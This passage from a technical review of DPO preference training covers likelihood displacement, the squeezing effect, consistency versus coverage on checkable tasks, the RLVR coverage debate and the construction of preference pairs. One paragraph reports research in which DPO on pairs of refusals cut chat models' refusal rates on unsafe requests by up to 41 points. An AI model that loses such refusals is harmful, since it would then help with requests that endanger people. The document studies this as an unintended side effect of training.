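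A pair's loss can also be low while the rejected answer remains the more likely one. If the reference model gives the rejected answer 100 times as often as the chosen one and training cuts this to ten times, the loss at $\beta=1$ is already 0.10. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this as training towards a negative margin. For such pairs, the floor can stay low even after training seems to have succeeded.

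More preference data constrains the model's distribution more tightly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the distribution that minimises the loss over a whole population of pairs. This distribution favours answers that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones.

A chosen answer that loses probability is not always a departure from the theory, either. In the previous section's three-answer example, the ideal model cut the middling answer from 50% to 36%, although that answer would be the chosen one in any pair with the worst. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a stronger argument, according to which the chosen answer's probability must fall on average. Over answers drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence, and so can't be positive. But this settles the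 matter only if the chosen answers are typical draws from the reference model. If both answers in each pair are such draws, the average log-ratio of the chosen answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

which can have either sign.

In practice, Cho and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, with the rejected ones falling more steeply. They had trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs. Even so, in the main experiment DPO scored 25.3 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and SFT scored 23.0.

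The two answers in a preference pair can lose only a tiny amount of probability, because they have so little to begin with. The chosen answers in Ren and Sutherland's experiments had an average log-probability of about −130 before SFT, which corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-56}$. In practice, no user will ever see either answer word for word. Training on a pair changes the score distribution because it also shifts the probability of similar answers, so the effect depends on which answers those are.

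### The "3D properties"

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) combine the gradient argument with the loose constraint. They predict that the likelihood of rejected answers will drop drastically, that training will degrade into merely suppressing those answers, and that probability will spread to answers outside the data.

Yan and colleagues first tested this on a toy model, a small network that chooses among ten answers to four prompts. Four of the answers were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. Each chosen or rejected answer started with a probability of 12%. Over 500 passes through the data, the chosen answers gained probability at first and then lost it, while the unseen answers gained. The effects were relatively mild when both answers in each pair were likely at the start. They say the toy model exaggerates the effects because it repeats the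 same pairs many times, whereas developers typically train on real pairs once.

They then trained real models, Baichuan2 with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The chosen and rejected answers came either from the 33-billion model or from outside sources, with the dataset's worked solutions as the chosen answers and a weaker Qwen model's answers as the rejected ones. GPT-4 graded the results. The table gives the figures for the 13-billion model, with changes in average log-probability per token.

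| Chosen / rejected answers from | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Full marks, MATH | Full marks, SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 6.0% | 46.3% |
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 7.9% | 52.8% |
| Dataset / Baichuan2 | +0.05 | −0.31 | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| Baichuan2 / Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 3.2% | 39.5% |

The rejected answers moved further than the chosen ones in every row but one, as Feng and colleagues would expect. The exception was the 33-billion-parameter model when the chosen answers came from the dataset and the rejected ones from Baichuan2. In that case, the chosen answers gained more than the rejected ones lost.

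Yan and colleagues attribute the best result to the slow decline in the likelihood of the rejected answers. That explanation doesn't fit the other runs, where the steepest decline went with the second-best scores. The only run in which the chosen answers became less likely was also the one that improved most, and the same was true of the larger model on MATH. So a fall in the likelihood of the chosen answers is a poor warning that the mean score will drop. The study doesn't show whether the gain came from raising the lowest scores or the highest ones.

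### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls but the chosen answers become less likely. The paper calls this benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, the model read a statement and said in one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and they averaged the results over ten runs with different prompts. Across three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the preferred token's probability dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while harmless variants such as lower-case "yes" gained. But when they trained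 two smaller models to prefer "No" to "Never", the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most.

The explanation lies in how a model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores another list for each token, the unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, as when "No" is chosen over "Never", most of what their unembeddings share cancels out, and what remains may match a third token better than it matches the chosen one.

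For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

Researchers trained models separately on five groups of 512 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, ordered from least to most similar by one measure of similarity between the two answers in a pair. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher similarity scores, but gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups.

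This helps explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Kim and colleagues found that one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and of others close to it in meaning, and they suggest that displacement comes from interference between many pairs. Razin and colleagues show that a single pair can cause displacement if its answers are similar, and agree that further pairs can make it worse.

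Benign displacement replaces one good wording with another, so the lowest, average and highest scores stay roughly the same, whereas catastrophic displacement brings the lowest scores down. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO was often training the model to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. They also note that DPO usually improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

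### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explain where the probability goes by looking at the downward push alone. Consider one choice among several options with probabilities $\pi_i$. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers the rejected option's log-probability changes the logits $z$ as follows:

$$z_l\to z_l-\eta\,(1-\pi_l),\qquad z_i\to z_i+\eta\,\pi_i\ \text{ for every other option}$$

Options that were already likely gain the most probability. The most likely one always gains, while unlikely ones generally lose probability, even if they are good. The effect is strongest when the rejected option was already unlikely, as it often is when another model or a person wrote it.

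The upward push on the chosen option has the opposite side effect. If the two answers were options in a single choice, each with an independent logit, the side effects would cancel and the chosen answer would always gain. This is why Razin and colleagues' one-token results depend on shared embeddings. In longer answers, the two pushes act on different tokens after different openings, so their side effects no longer cancel.

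To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT and then DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers for 500 prompts, along with paraphrases and other texts. All of these became less likely during DPO. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes. The model was therefore putting much more probability on its top token at each step, although these tokens don't form an answer it would write, because each is predicted from the preceding text of the chosen answer.

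An experiment by Ren and Sutherland gives some evidence that squeezing does harm. During SFT, they trained one model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would no longer push down improbable text. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against a model fine-tuned only on the chosen answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

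### Four answers, two destinations

Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt. A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one. C is mediocre but already likely, and D is excellent but rare. Neither C nor D appears in the preference data.

In the displacement case, shared weights raise A's logit by 1 and D's by 3, because D lies further in the direction that separates A from B. The squeezing case applies the rule above for one downward step on B with $\eta=1$ and leaves out the direct push on A.

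| | Score | Before | Displacement to D | Squeezing to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 8 | 20% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| B (rejected) | 2 | 10% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| C (likely) | 5 | 60% | 18.4% | 73.4% |
| D (rare) | 9 | 10% | 61.8% | 7.4% |
| Mean score | | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Expected worst of four | | 4.0 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Expected best of four | | 7.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |

A developer who watched only A and B could barely tell displacement from squeezing. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64 in both cases. But displacement to D raises the floor, mean and top, while squeezing to C raises the floor, leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the top.

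Squeezing is harmful here only because the most likely answer is mediocre. If C scored 9 and D scored 5, the same probabilities would raise the mean from 7.7 to 8.3. The effect of squeezing therefore depends heavily on how good the model's most likely answer was before DPO began.

### When is the effect large?

Later work mostly accepts that squeezing happens but disagrees about its cause. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), adds that squeezing intensifies late in training, when the rejected answers have become very unlikely. This fits the toy model of Yan and colleagues, where the chosen answers gained first and lost later. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates from the chosen ones. In its account, their gradient stays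 too large even though their loss is small, so the problem isn't inherent in learning from preferences. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where errors grow fastest under a downward push. It proves that a training method that avoids sharply curved regions reduces squeezing.

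Average log-probabilities can also fall while some parts of the distribution rise. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared log-probabilities on test data before and after DPO and found this pattern for both chosen and rejected answers.

Squeezing can also occur without displacement. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from a small Qwen model. They built pairs from five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the model's most likely answer, which was not a preferred one. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. Accuracy on such a prompt depends on whether the correct answers or the omitted answer gain more probability, which can't be determined from the probabilities of the paired answers alone.

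## On tasks with checkable answers, does DPO raise consistency more than coverage?

When a program can check answers, researchers can have a model attempt each problem several times before and after DPO, then compare the changes in consistency (pass^k) and coverage (pass@k). Ganguly and colleagues did this for Sequent-Prover, and consistency rose by about ten times as many percentage points as coverage. But the untrained models already solved nearly every problem within four attempts, which left coverage little room to rise, and SFT produced most of the gain in the smaller models. In a separate test on harder problems, further SFT raised consistency as much as DPO did.

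### Nine checkpoints on 7,254 problems

Sequent-Prover models answer questions using Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true at once. The model translates the question into Z3's input language, runs the code, reads the result, fixes any errors and then answers. To test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the model can use Z3 to check whether the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows.

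The training data came from another model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, which attempted most training problems three times. SFT trained the Sequent-Prover models on attempts that reached the right answer through a meaningful Z3 check. DPO then used these attempts as the chosen answers. The rejected answers were wrong, unfinished or malformed attempts, and some that reached the right answer with weak support from Z3. The SFT model was the reference, and $\beta$ was 0.1.

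Ganguly and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They tested each one at three stages on 37 benchmarks, including logic puzzles, arithmetic, spatial reasoning, law school admission questions and general knowledge. Each of the nine checkpoints attempted every problem four times at a temperature of 0.9.

| Model | Stage | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
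| 4B | Base | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| 4B | SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| 4B | DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B | Base | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| 9B | SFT | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| 9B | DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| 27B | Base | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 27B | SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 27B | DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

After both stages of training, one attempt by the 4B model succeeded as often as four attempts by its base version.

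The 4B base model solved 4,660 problems on all four attempts, 2,379 on one to three attempts, and 215 on none. The DPO model solved 96.5% of the first group and 86.7% of the second on all four attempts, and it solved 95.8% of the third at least once. Together with the overall pass^4, these percentages imply that the DPO model solved about 90 of the 215 problems the base model never solved on all four attempts. Some of the change between the two models is regression to the mean, which a later section covers.

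The larger models had less room to improve. The 9B base model failed every attempt on only 41 problems, and the 27B base model on 13. Of those 13, the SFT model solved 11 at least once and the DPO model 12.

### How much of the gain came from DPO?

For the 4B model, SFT produced about nine-tenths of the improvement in both consistency (pass^4) and coverage (pass@4). It added 25.1 points to pass^4 and 2.5 to pass@4, and DPO then added 2.5 points to pass^4 and 0.2–0.3 to pass@4. Both stages therefore raised consistency roughly ten times as much as coverage, so DPO's gains were not noticeably more weighted towards consistency than SFT's.

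DPO's contribution may be even smaller. Ganguly and colleagues averaged the per-benchmark differences between the 4B SFT and DPO models and found a gain in pass^4 of only 0.8 points. Weighting the benchmarks equally can't explain the gap, because all but one have 200 problems each.

In the 27B model, by contrast, SFT slightly lowered pass^4, and DPO raised it above the base model's level. About 90 of the roughly 110 extra problems that the DPO model solved every time were in the hard-reasoning and spatial categories. On the spatial benchmarks, SFT lowered pass^4 from 91.2% to 85.8% and DPO raised it to 92.3%, so much of DPO's gain there recovered what SFT had lost.

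These comparisons don't show whether the preference pairs mattered or whether any further training would have helped. Ganguly and colleagues therefore trained another 4B model with more SFT instead of DPO, using the same amount of computation. They compared the models on five harder benchmarks with 200 problems each. They also tried a version of DPO that gives correct but weakly supported attempts a middle level of preference.

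| Training of the 4B model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| SFT, then three-level DPO | 58.6% | 69.9% | 41.9% |

Additional SFT matched DPO on pass^4, so the rise in consistency doesn't depend on preference pairs. DPO led in coverage by 1.8 points, or 18 problems out of 1,000. That lead would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 85 problems that only one of the two models solved. Three-level DPO had lower coverage than the SFT model it started from, so learning from preferences doesn't always preserve coverage.

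The scores in this table are much lower than those in the main evaluation, where the 4B SFT model averaged 86.7% per attempt on the three spatial benchmarks among these five. The rows can be compared with one another, but not with the main results.

### Did only consistency rise?

In the main evaluation, coverage had little room to rise because the 4B base model failed all four attempts on only 3.0% of problems. That share fell to 0.2% in the DPO model, a reduction of 93%. The share of problems that the model failed at least once fell from 35.9% to 8.3%, a reduction of 77%. Relative to the room available, coverage improved more than consistency.

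This is also true of the DPO stage alone. The 4B SFT and DPO models solved 7,213 of the same problems at least once. The DPO model solved another 25 that the SFT model never solved, and the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model never solved. The number of unsolved problems therefore fell by about half, from 33 to 16, while the number not solved every time fell by about a quarter. If the two models had been equally likely to solve each of the 33 problems that only one of them solved, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.5%. The counts were 13 and 8 for the 9B model, a difference that could easily be chance, and 7 and 0 for the 27B model.

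So coverage rose as well as consistency. But the harder benchmarks are a better test of whether consistency rises *more*, because the SFT model left 285 of the 1,000 problems unsolved, which left room for coverage to rise. DPO reduced the number of unsolved problems by only 3, while it increased the number solved on every attempt by 30.

As the section on theory showed, exponential reweighting raises consistency more than coverage on problems that a model already solves more often than not. Any other method that raised the odds of a correct answer by the same factor would do the same. The pattern in Sequent-Prover is therefore weak evidence that DPO has a special tendency to remove bad answers.

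Four-attempt coverage is also a poor measure of ability on these benchmarks, because most of the tasks offer a fixed set of answers. Four random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 94% of the time, and four guesses at a four-option question do so 68% of the time. A model that misses a yes-or-no question four times in a row is probably making a systematic error. Some of the gain in coverage may therefore come from correcting such errors, and some from luckier guesses.

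Ganguly and colleagues measured how much the structure of the Z3 programs varied between attempts at the same problem. At all three model sizes, it varied less after training than in the base model, but the reduction was slightly smaller for the DPO models than for the SFT models. More uniform programs therefore don't explain why the DPO models became more consistent.

They also gave the 4B base model and its fully trained version 16 attempts at each of 180 problems. The trained model's lead in problems solved at least once shrank as the number of attempts grew, from 21.2 points at one attempt to 10.0 at four and 5.6 at sixteen (96.7% against 91.1%). Its lead in consistency was much wider. It solved 57.2% of the problems on all sixteen attempts (pass^16), against 13.9% for the base model. This experiment doesn't separate the effects of SFT and DPO.

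### More attempts and harder problems

In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, WMSS, with DPO at up to 64 attempts. WMSS mixes the predictions of an earlier, weaker version of a model into its training, to push the model harder away from wrong tokens to which the weaker version still gives substantial probability. The DPO and WMSS models started from the same SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-4B-Base and were trained on the same mathematics problems. For DPO, the researchers sampled four answers per problem from that checkpoint and paired the first correct answer with the first incorrect one.

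| Test | DPO, pass@1 | DPO, pass@64 | WMSS, pass@1 | WMSS, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 14.2% | 30.0% | 18.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC23 (40 problems) | 42.8% | 75.0% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | 70.9% | 93.4% | 75.3% | 93.2% |

AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions. On each test, the two models' pass@1 scores differ by about 4 to 7 points, but their pass@64 scores differ by a single problem. Two training methods can therefore produce clearly different first-try accuracy while solving almost the same number of problems over many attempts. Chen and colleagues don't give the SFT checkpoint's scores at each number of attempts, so we can't tell from this comparison whether DPO raised or lowered coverage. But much of the model's success was still unreliable after DPO. On AMC23, it solved three-quarters of the problems within 64 attempts but fewer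 than half on a typical attempt.

If DPO raises coverage, the gain should also appear on problems that are hard for the starting model. In *Focused-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five programming models on pairs of their own programs and reported results by difficulty on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The table gives accuracy before and after standard DPO.

| Starting model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
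|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B | 69.2% → 68.5% | 22.0% → 23.3% | 3.4% → 1.9% |
| DeepSeekCoder-Instruct-6.7B | 45.3% → 46.2% | 9.1% → 9.4% | 0.9% → 0.7% |
| MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B | 48.1% → 49.1% | 10.7% → 10.9% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.7% → 57.7% | 15.0% → 15.1% | 1.7% → 1.5% |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 39.9% → 41.2% | 7.4% → 7.9% | 0.4% → 0.4% |

Accuracy on hard problems stayed flat or fell after DPO for four of the five models. This fits the idea that DPO mainly helps with problems a model can already sometimes solve, but the evidence is weak. The models gave one answer per problem at temperature zero, so the figures measure neither consistency nor coverage. Gains on the easier problems were small, and the same proportional increase in the odds of success on hard problems would have been too small to see. The largest fall, from 3.4% to 1.9%, isn't specific to DPO,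 since SFT lowered the same model's score to 1.5%.

Zhang and colleagues' other experiments suggest why repeated attempts at a programming problem give such different results. They compared pairs of correct and incorrect programs that differed only in the middle. When Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B continued from the correct middle, 90% of its programs worked, but only 3% did when it continued from the incorrect one. The model showed little preference between the two versions, even though its developers had trained it with SFT and DPO on millions of examples. If an attempt's success depends on one short passage, making the correct version of that passage more likely could greatly improve consistency without teaching the model a new solution.

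Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the DPO loss to give the differing passage twice the weight. This raised accuracy on hard problems for all five models, for example from 3.4% to 4.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B. So the weak results on hard problems don't reflect a general limit on learning from preference pairs.

DPO can also make a model worse at tasks with checkable answers. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) reports that standard DPO cut a Llama-3-8B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to 62.3% and a Qwen2-7B model's from 88.3% to 27.3%, again measured with one answer per question at temperature zero. A DeepSeekMath model improved slightly, from 86.4% to 87.3%. In contrast, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 report higher pass@k after DPO. The next section examines that result and the preference pairs they used.

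### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied coverage in much more detail for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) than for DPO. In RLVR, a model samples answers to problems, an automatic check marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RLVR version when both had 128 attempts.

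The distribution of accuracy across problems explains how this can happen. After RLVR, one model had more problems that it solved almost every time, fewer that it solved only occasionally, and more that it never solved. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

With enough attempts, a model can stumble on the right number by bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program must pass a whole set of tests.

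Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but does not add new reasoning abilities. One of their arguments is that the base model assigns high probability to the RLVR model's answers, but they tested this on only two problems. The crossover in the pass@k curves is stronger evidence, since it appeared across several models and tasks.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the inference that a model with lower coverage has gained no new ability. It tracked individual problems during training and found that some unsolved ones became solvable. The total number of solvable problems still fell because the model lost more than it gained. When training used only problems on which all eight initial attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the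 Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that concentrating probability helps on easy problems, but that the model needs to keep probability spread across different solutions on borderline ones.

Other researchers argue that RLVR can teach a model to combine simple skills into more complex ones, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), supporters of this view expect new solutions to appear when tasks are unfamiliar and training is long enough. A fixed pass@256 score can't show whether they are right, because it combines gains and losses in one number.

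*The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that training doesn't always reduce coverage. It compared SFT with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm, using the same starting model and dataset. With 256 attempts per problem, SFT maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% to SFT's 36.0% with one attempt, but SFT scored 66.9% to DAPO's 55.2% with 256.

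### Why a gain on some problems can cost others

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) explains the crossover by assuming that a model has a limited number of strategies that it reuses across many problems. Training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often overall, using the same exponential reweighting as DPO's theoretical optimum.

Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the problems in a set and never the rest, while strategy B solves only the remaining 20%. The model initially picks A 70% of the time, and training raises this to 95%. Its pass@1 rises from 62% to 77%, and its pass^4 from 19% to 65%. But pass@4 falls from 95% to 84%, because the model now rarely tries B on the problems that need it.

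Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, every gain in pass@1 must lower accuracy on at least one problem. If, in addition, the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies whose success rates are below the base model's average, the base model is certain to overtake the trained one given enough attempts. If a more successful strategy also works on those problems, the base model may not overtake the trained one.

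The theorem also depends on problems sharing strategies. If the model could adjust its behaviour on each problem independently, training would never lower accuracy on any of them. DPO's theoretical optimum assumes this independence, but in practice DPO changes weights that all prompts share, so a preference learned on one problem can make the model less likely to try a useful approach on another.

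### What carries over to DPO

The mechanism also applies to DPO, but the measured losses may not, because Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning algorithms and DPO was not one of them. Those algorithms keep sampling new answers from the model as it changes, whereas standard DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs.

DPO's tie to the reference model doesn't guarantee that it preserves coverage. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to one of their algorithms, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. Raising an RLVR model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not restore the lost coverage either, so overly predictable token choices can't be the only cause.

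The source of the answers also affects which problems DPO trains on. Chen and colleagues made DPO pairs only for problems where four samples from the model included at least one right and one wrong answer. A problem that the model solves half the time has an 88% chance of producing a pair, but one that it solves 5% of the time has only a 19% chance, and one that it never solves produces none. This concentrates training on problems where the model is inconsistent, much as RLVR does.

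Sequent-Prover was trained on pairs from another model, which could include solutions it would rarely have found itself. Yue and colleagues found that learning from another model can expand coverage. A model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they compared. Sequent-Prover's higher coverage therefore doesn't contradict their findings on RLVR, nor does it show that DPO would expand coverage if a model learned only from its own answers.

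The small number of attempts also limits the comparison. Ganguly and colleagues compared SFT with DPO at four attempts per problem, while many of the crossovers in the RLVR studies appeared only after tens or hundreds. In the Minerva experiment, DAPO led by nearly 5 points at one attempt but trailed by 12 points at 256.

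## Which preference pairs lift the floor, and which lift the top?

Developers build preference pairs in three main ways. They can compare the best and worst of the model's own answers, compare a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, or supply a correct solution to a problem that the model always gets wrong. In most experiments on this choice, researchers report only average scores or win rates, so we have to infer the effect on the floor and the top from how they built the pairs.

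### From pairs to a target distribution

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives a formula for the distribution that minimises the DPO loss over a large population of pairs:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p_w$ is how often answer $y$ appears as the chosen answer to prompt $x$, and $p_l$ is how often it appears as the rejected one. The proof assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent draws.

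Suppose a developer draws five answers from the reference model, chooses the best, and rejects another answer drawn at random from the same model. If $F$ is the share of answers that score no higher than a given answer, that answer is $5F^4$ times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's target distribution multiplies the answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to $F^{40}$, which is equivalent to picking the best of 41 reference answers. For normally distributed scores, reaching this target would raise the floor (the 5th percentile) by 3.1 standard deviations and the top (the 95th) by 1.4. In practice, training stops well short of it.

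The paper also proves that training doesn't change the probability of an excellent answer that never appears in the pairs. In a real model, shared weights can still change that probability, but training can reliably raise the top of the score distribution only if the pairs contain excellent answers or ones that resemble them.

### The best and worst of the model's own answers

If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in a hundred attempts, a set of five samples will include it 5% of the time, and a set of 200 will include it 87% of the time. Drawing more samples should therefore improve the chosen answers used in training and strengthen training's effect on the top scores.

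In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that drawing more samples per prompt didn't improve results with the usual method of pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest. They trained four Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored the samples with a reward model, and increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline model's, win rates fluctuated or fell as the number of samples grew, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

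To find out why, they marked seven points in each prompt's reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings, for each of the four starting models. The best results came from choosing an answer at the maximum or two standard deviations above the mean, and rejecting an answer two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the points two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the usual recipe. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation *above* the mean, the win rate was 34.6%.

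Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting. Another possible reason is that the worst of 200 answers is a rare failure, so making it rarer does little to raise the floor, and the model may learn to avoid only the most obvious faults.

When there are too few samples to estimate the score distribution, they recommend using the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. With this rule, win rates generally rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200. But the worst of five normally distributed scores is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and it is more than two below only 11% of the time. The evidence therefore supports rejecting an answer that is clearly bad but not extreme,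 rather than one at an exact point in the distribution.

The benefit of extra samples was also small. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 49.1%, compared with the 48.2% another team had reported for the usual recipe with five samples. The uncorrected rate rose from 47.5% to 50.2%. Both measures are win rates, so they don't show whether using better answers as the chosen ones raised the top of the score distribution.

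### A stronger model's answer against a weaker model's

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on preference pairs in which both answers came from other models. For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer would usually be better and used no judge to compare the two.

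A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on this data using either further SFT on the chosen answers alone or DPO on the pairs. The table shows four of the ten benchmarks included in its average: two in mathematics, one in programming and one in following instructions.

| | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
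| Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 70.3 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on chosen answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.9 | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered Olmo 3's score on all ten benchmarks, even though Qwen3-32B was much better than Olmo 3 on every one. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were worse than the examples Olmo 3 had already learned from. DPO with the same chosen answers raised seven scores and lowered three, including IFEval.

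They favour the delta learning hypothesis, from earlier work by Geng and colleagues, as the explanation. It holds that the value of a preference pair depends mainly on the difference in quality between its two answers, and much less on how good either one is. If so, a model can learn from a pair even when imitating the chosen answer would make the model worse.

The formula for the target distribution shows how this could happen. Suppose Qwen3-32B checks its work in 60% of its answers, Qwen3-0.6B in 20%, and the model in training in 80%. SFT on the larger model's answers would pull the rate down towards 60%. The odds of checking are 1.5 for the larger model and 0.25 for the smaller one, a ratio of 6. At $\beta=1$, DPO's target instead multiplies the trained model's initial odds by this ratio, from 4 to 24, which raises the rate to 96%. The trained model can therefore show a good habit more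 often than either of the models that wrote the pairs.

In principle, pairs of this kind can affect the whole score distribution. They can raise the floor by making the smaller model's typical mistakes rarer, and raise the top by making methods that the larger model uses more often common. Training has less effect on mistakes that the two Qwen models make equally often, because the pairs contain no contrast in how often those mistakes appear.

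### Do the Olmo 3 results show more than sharpening?

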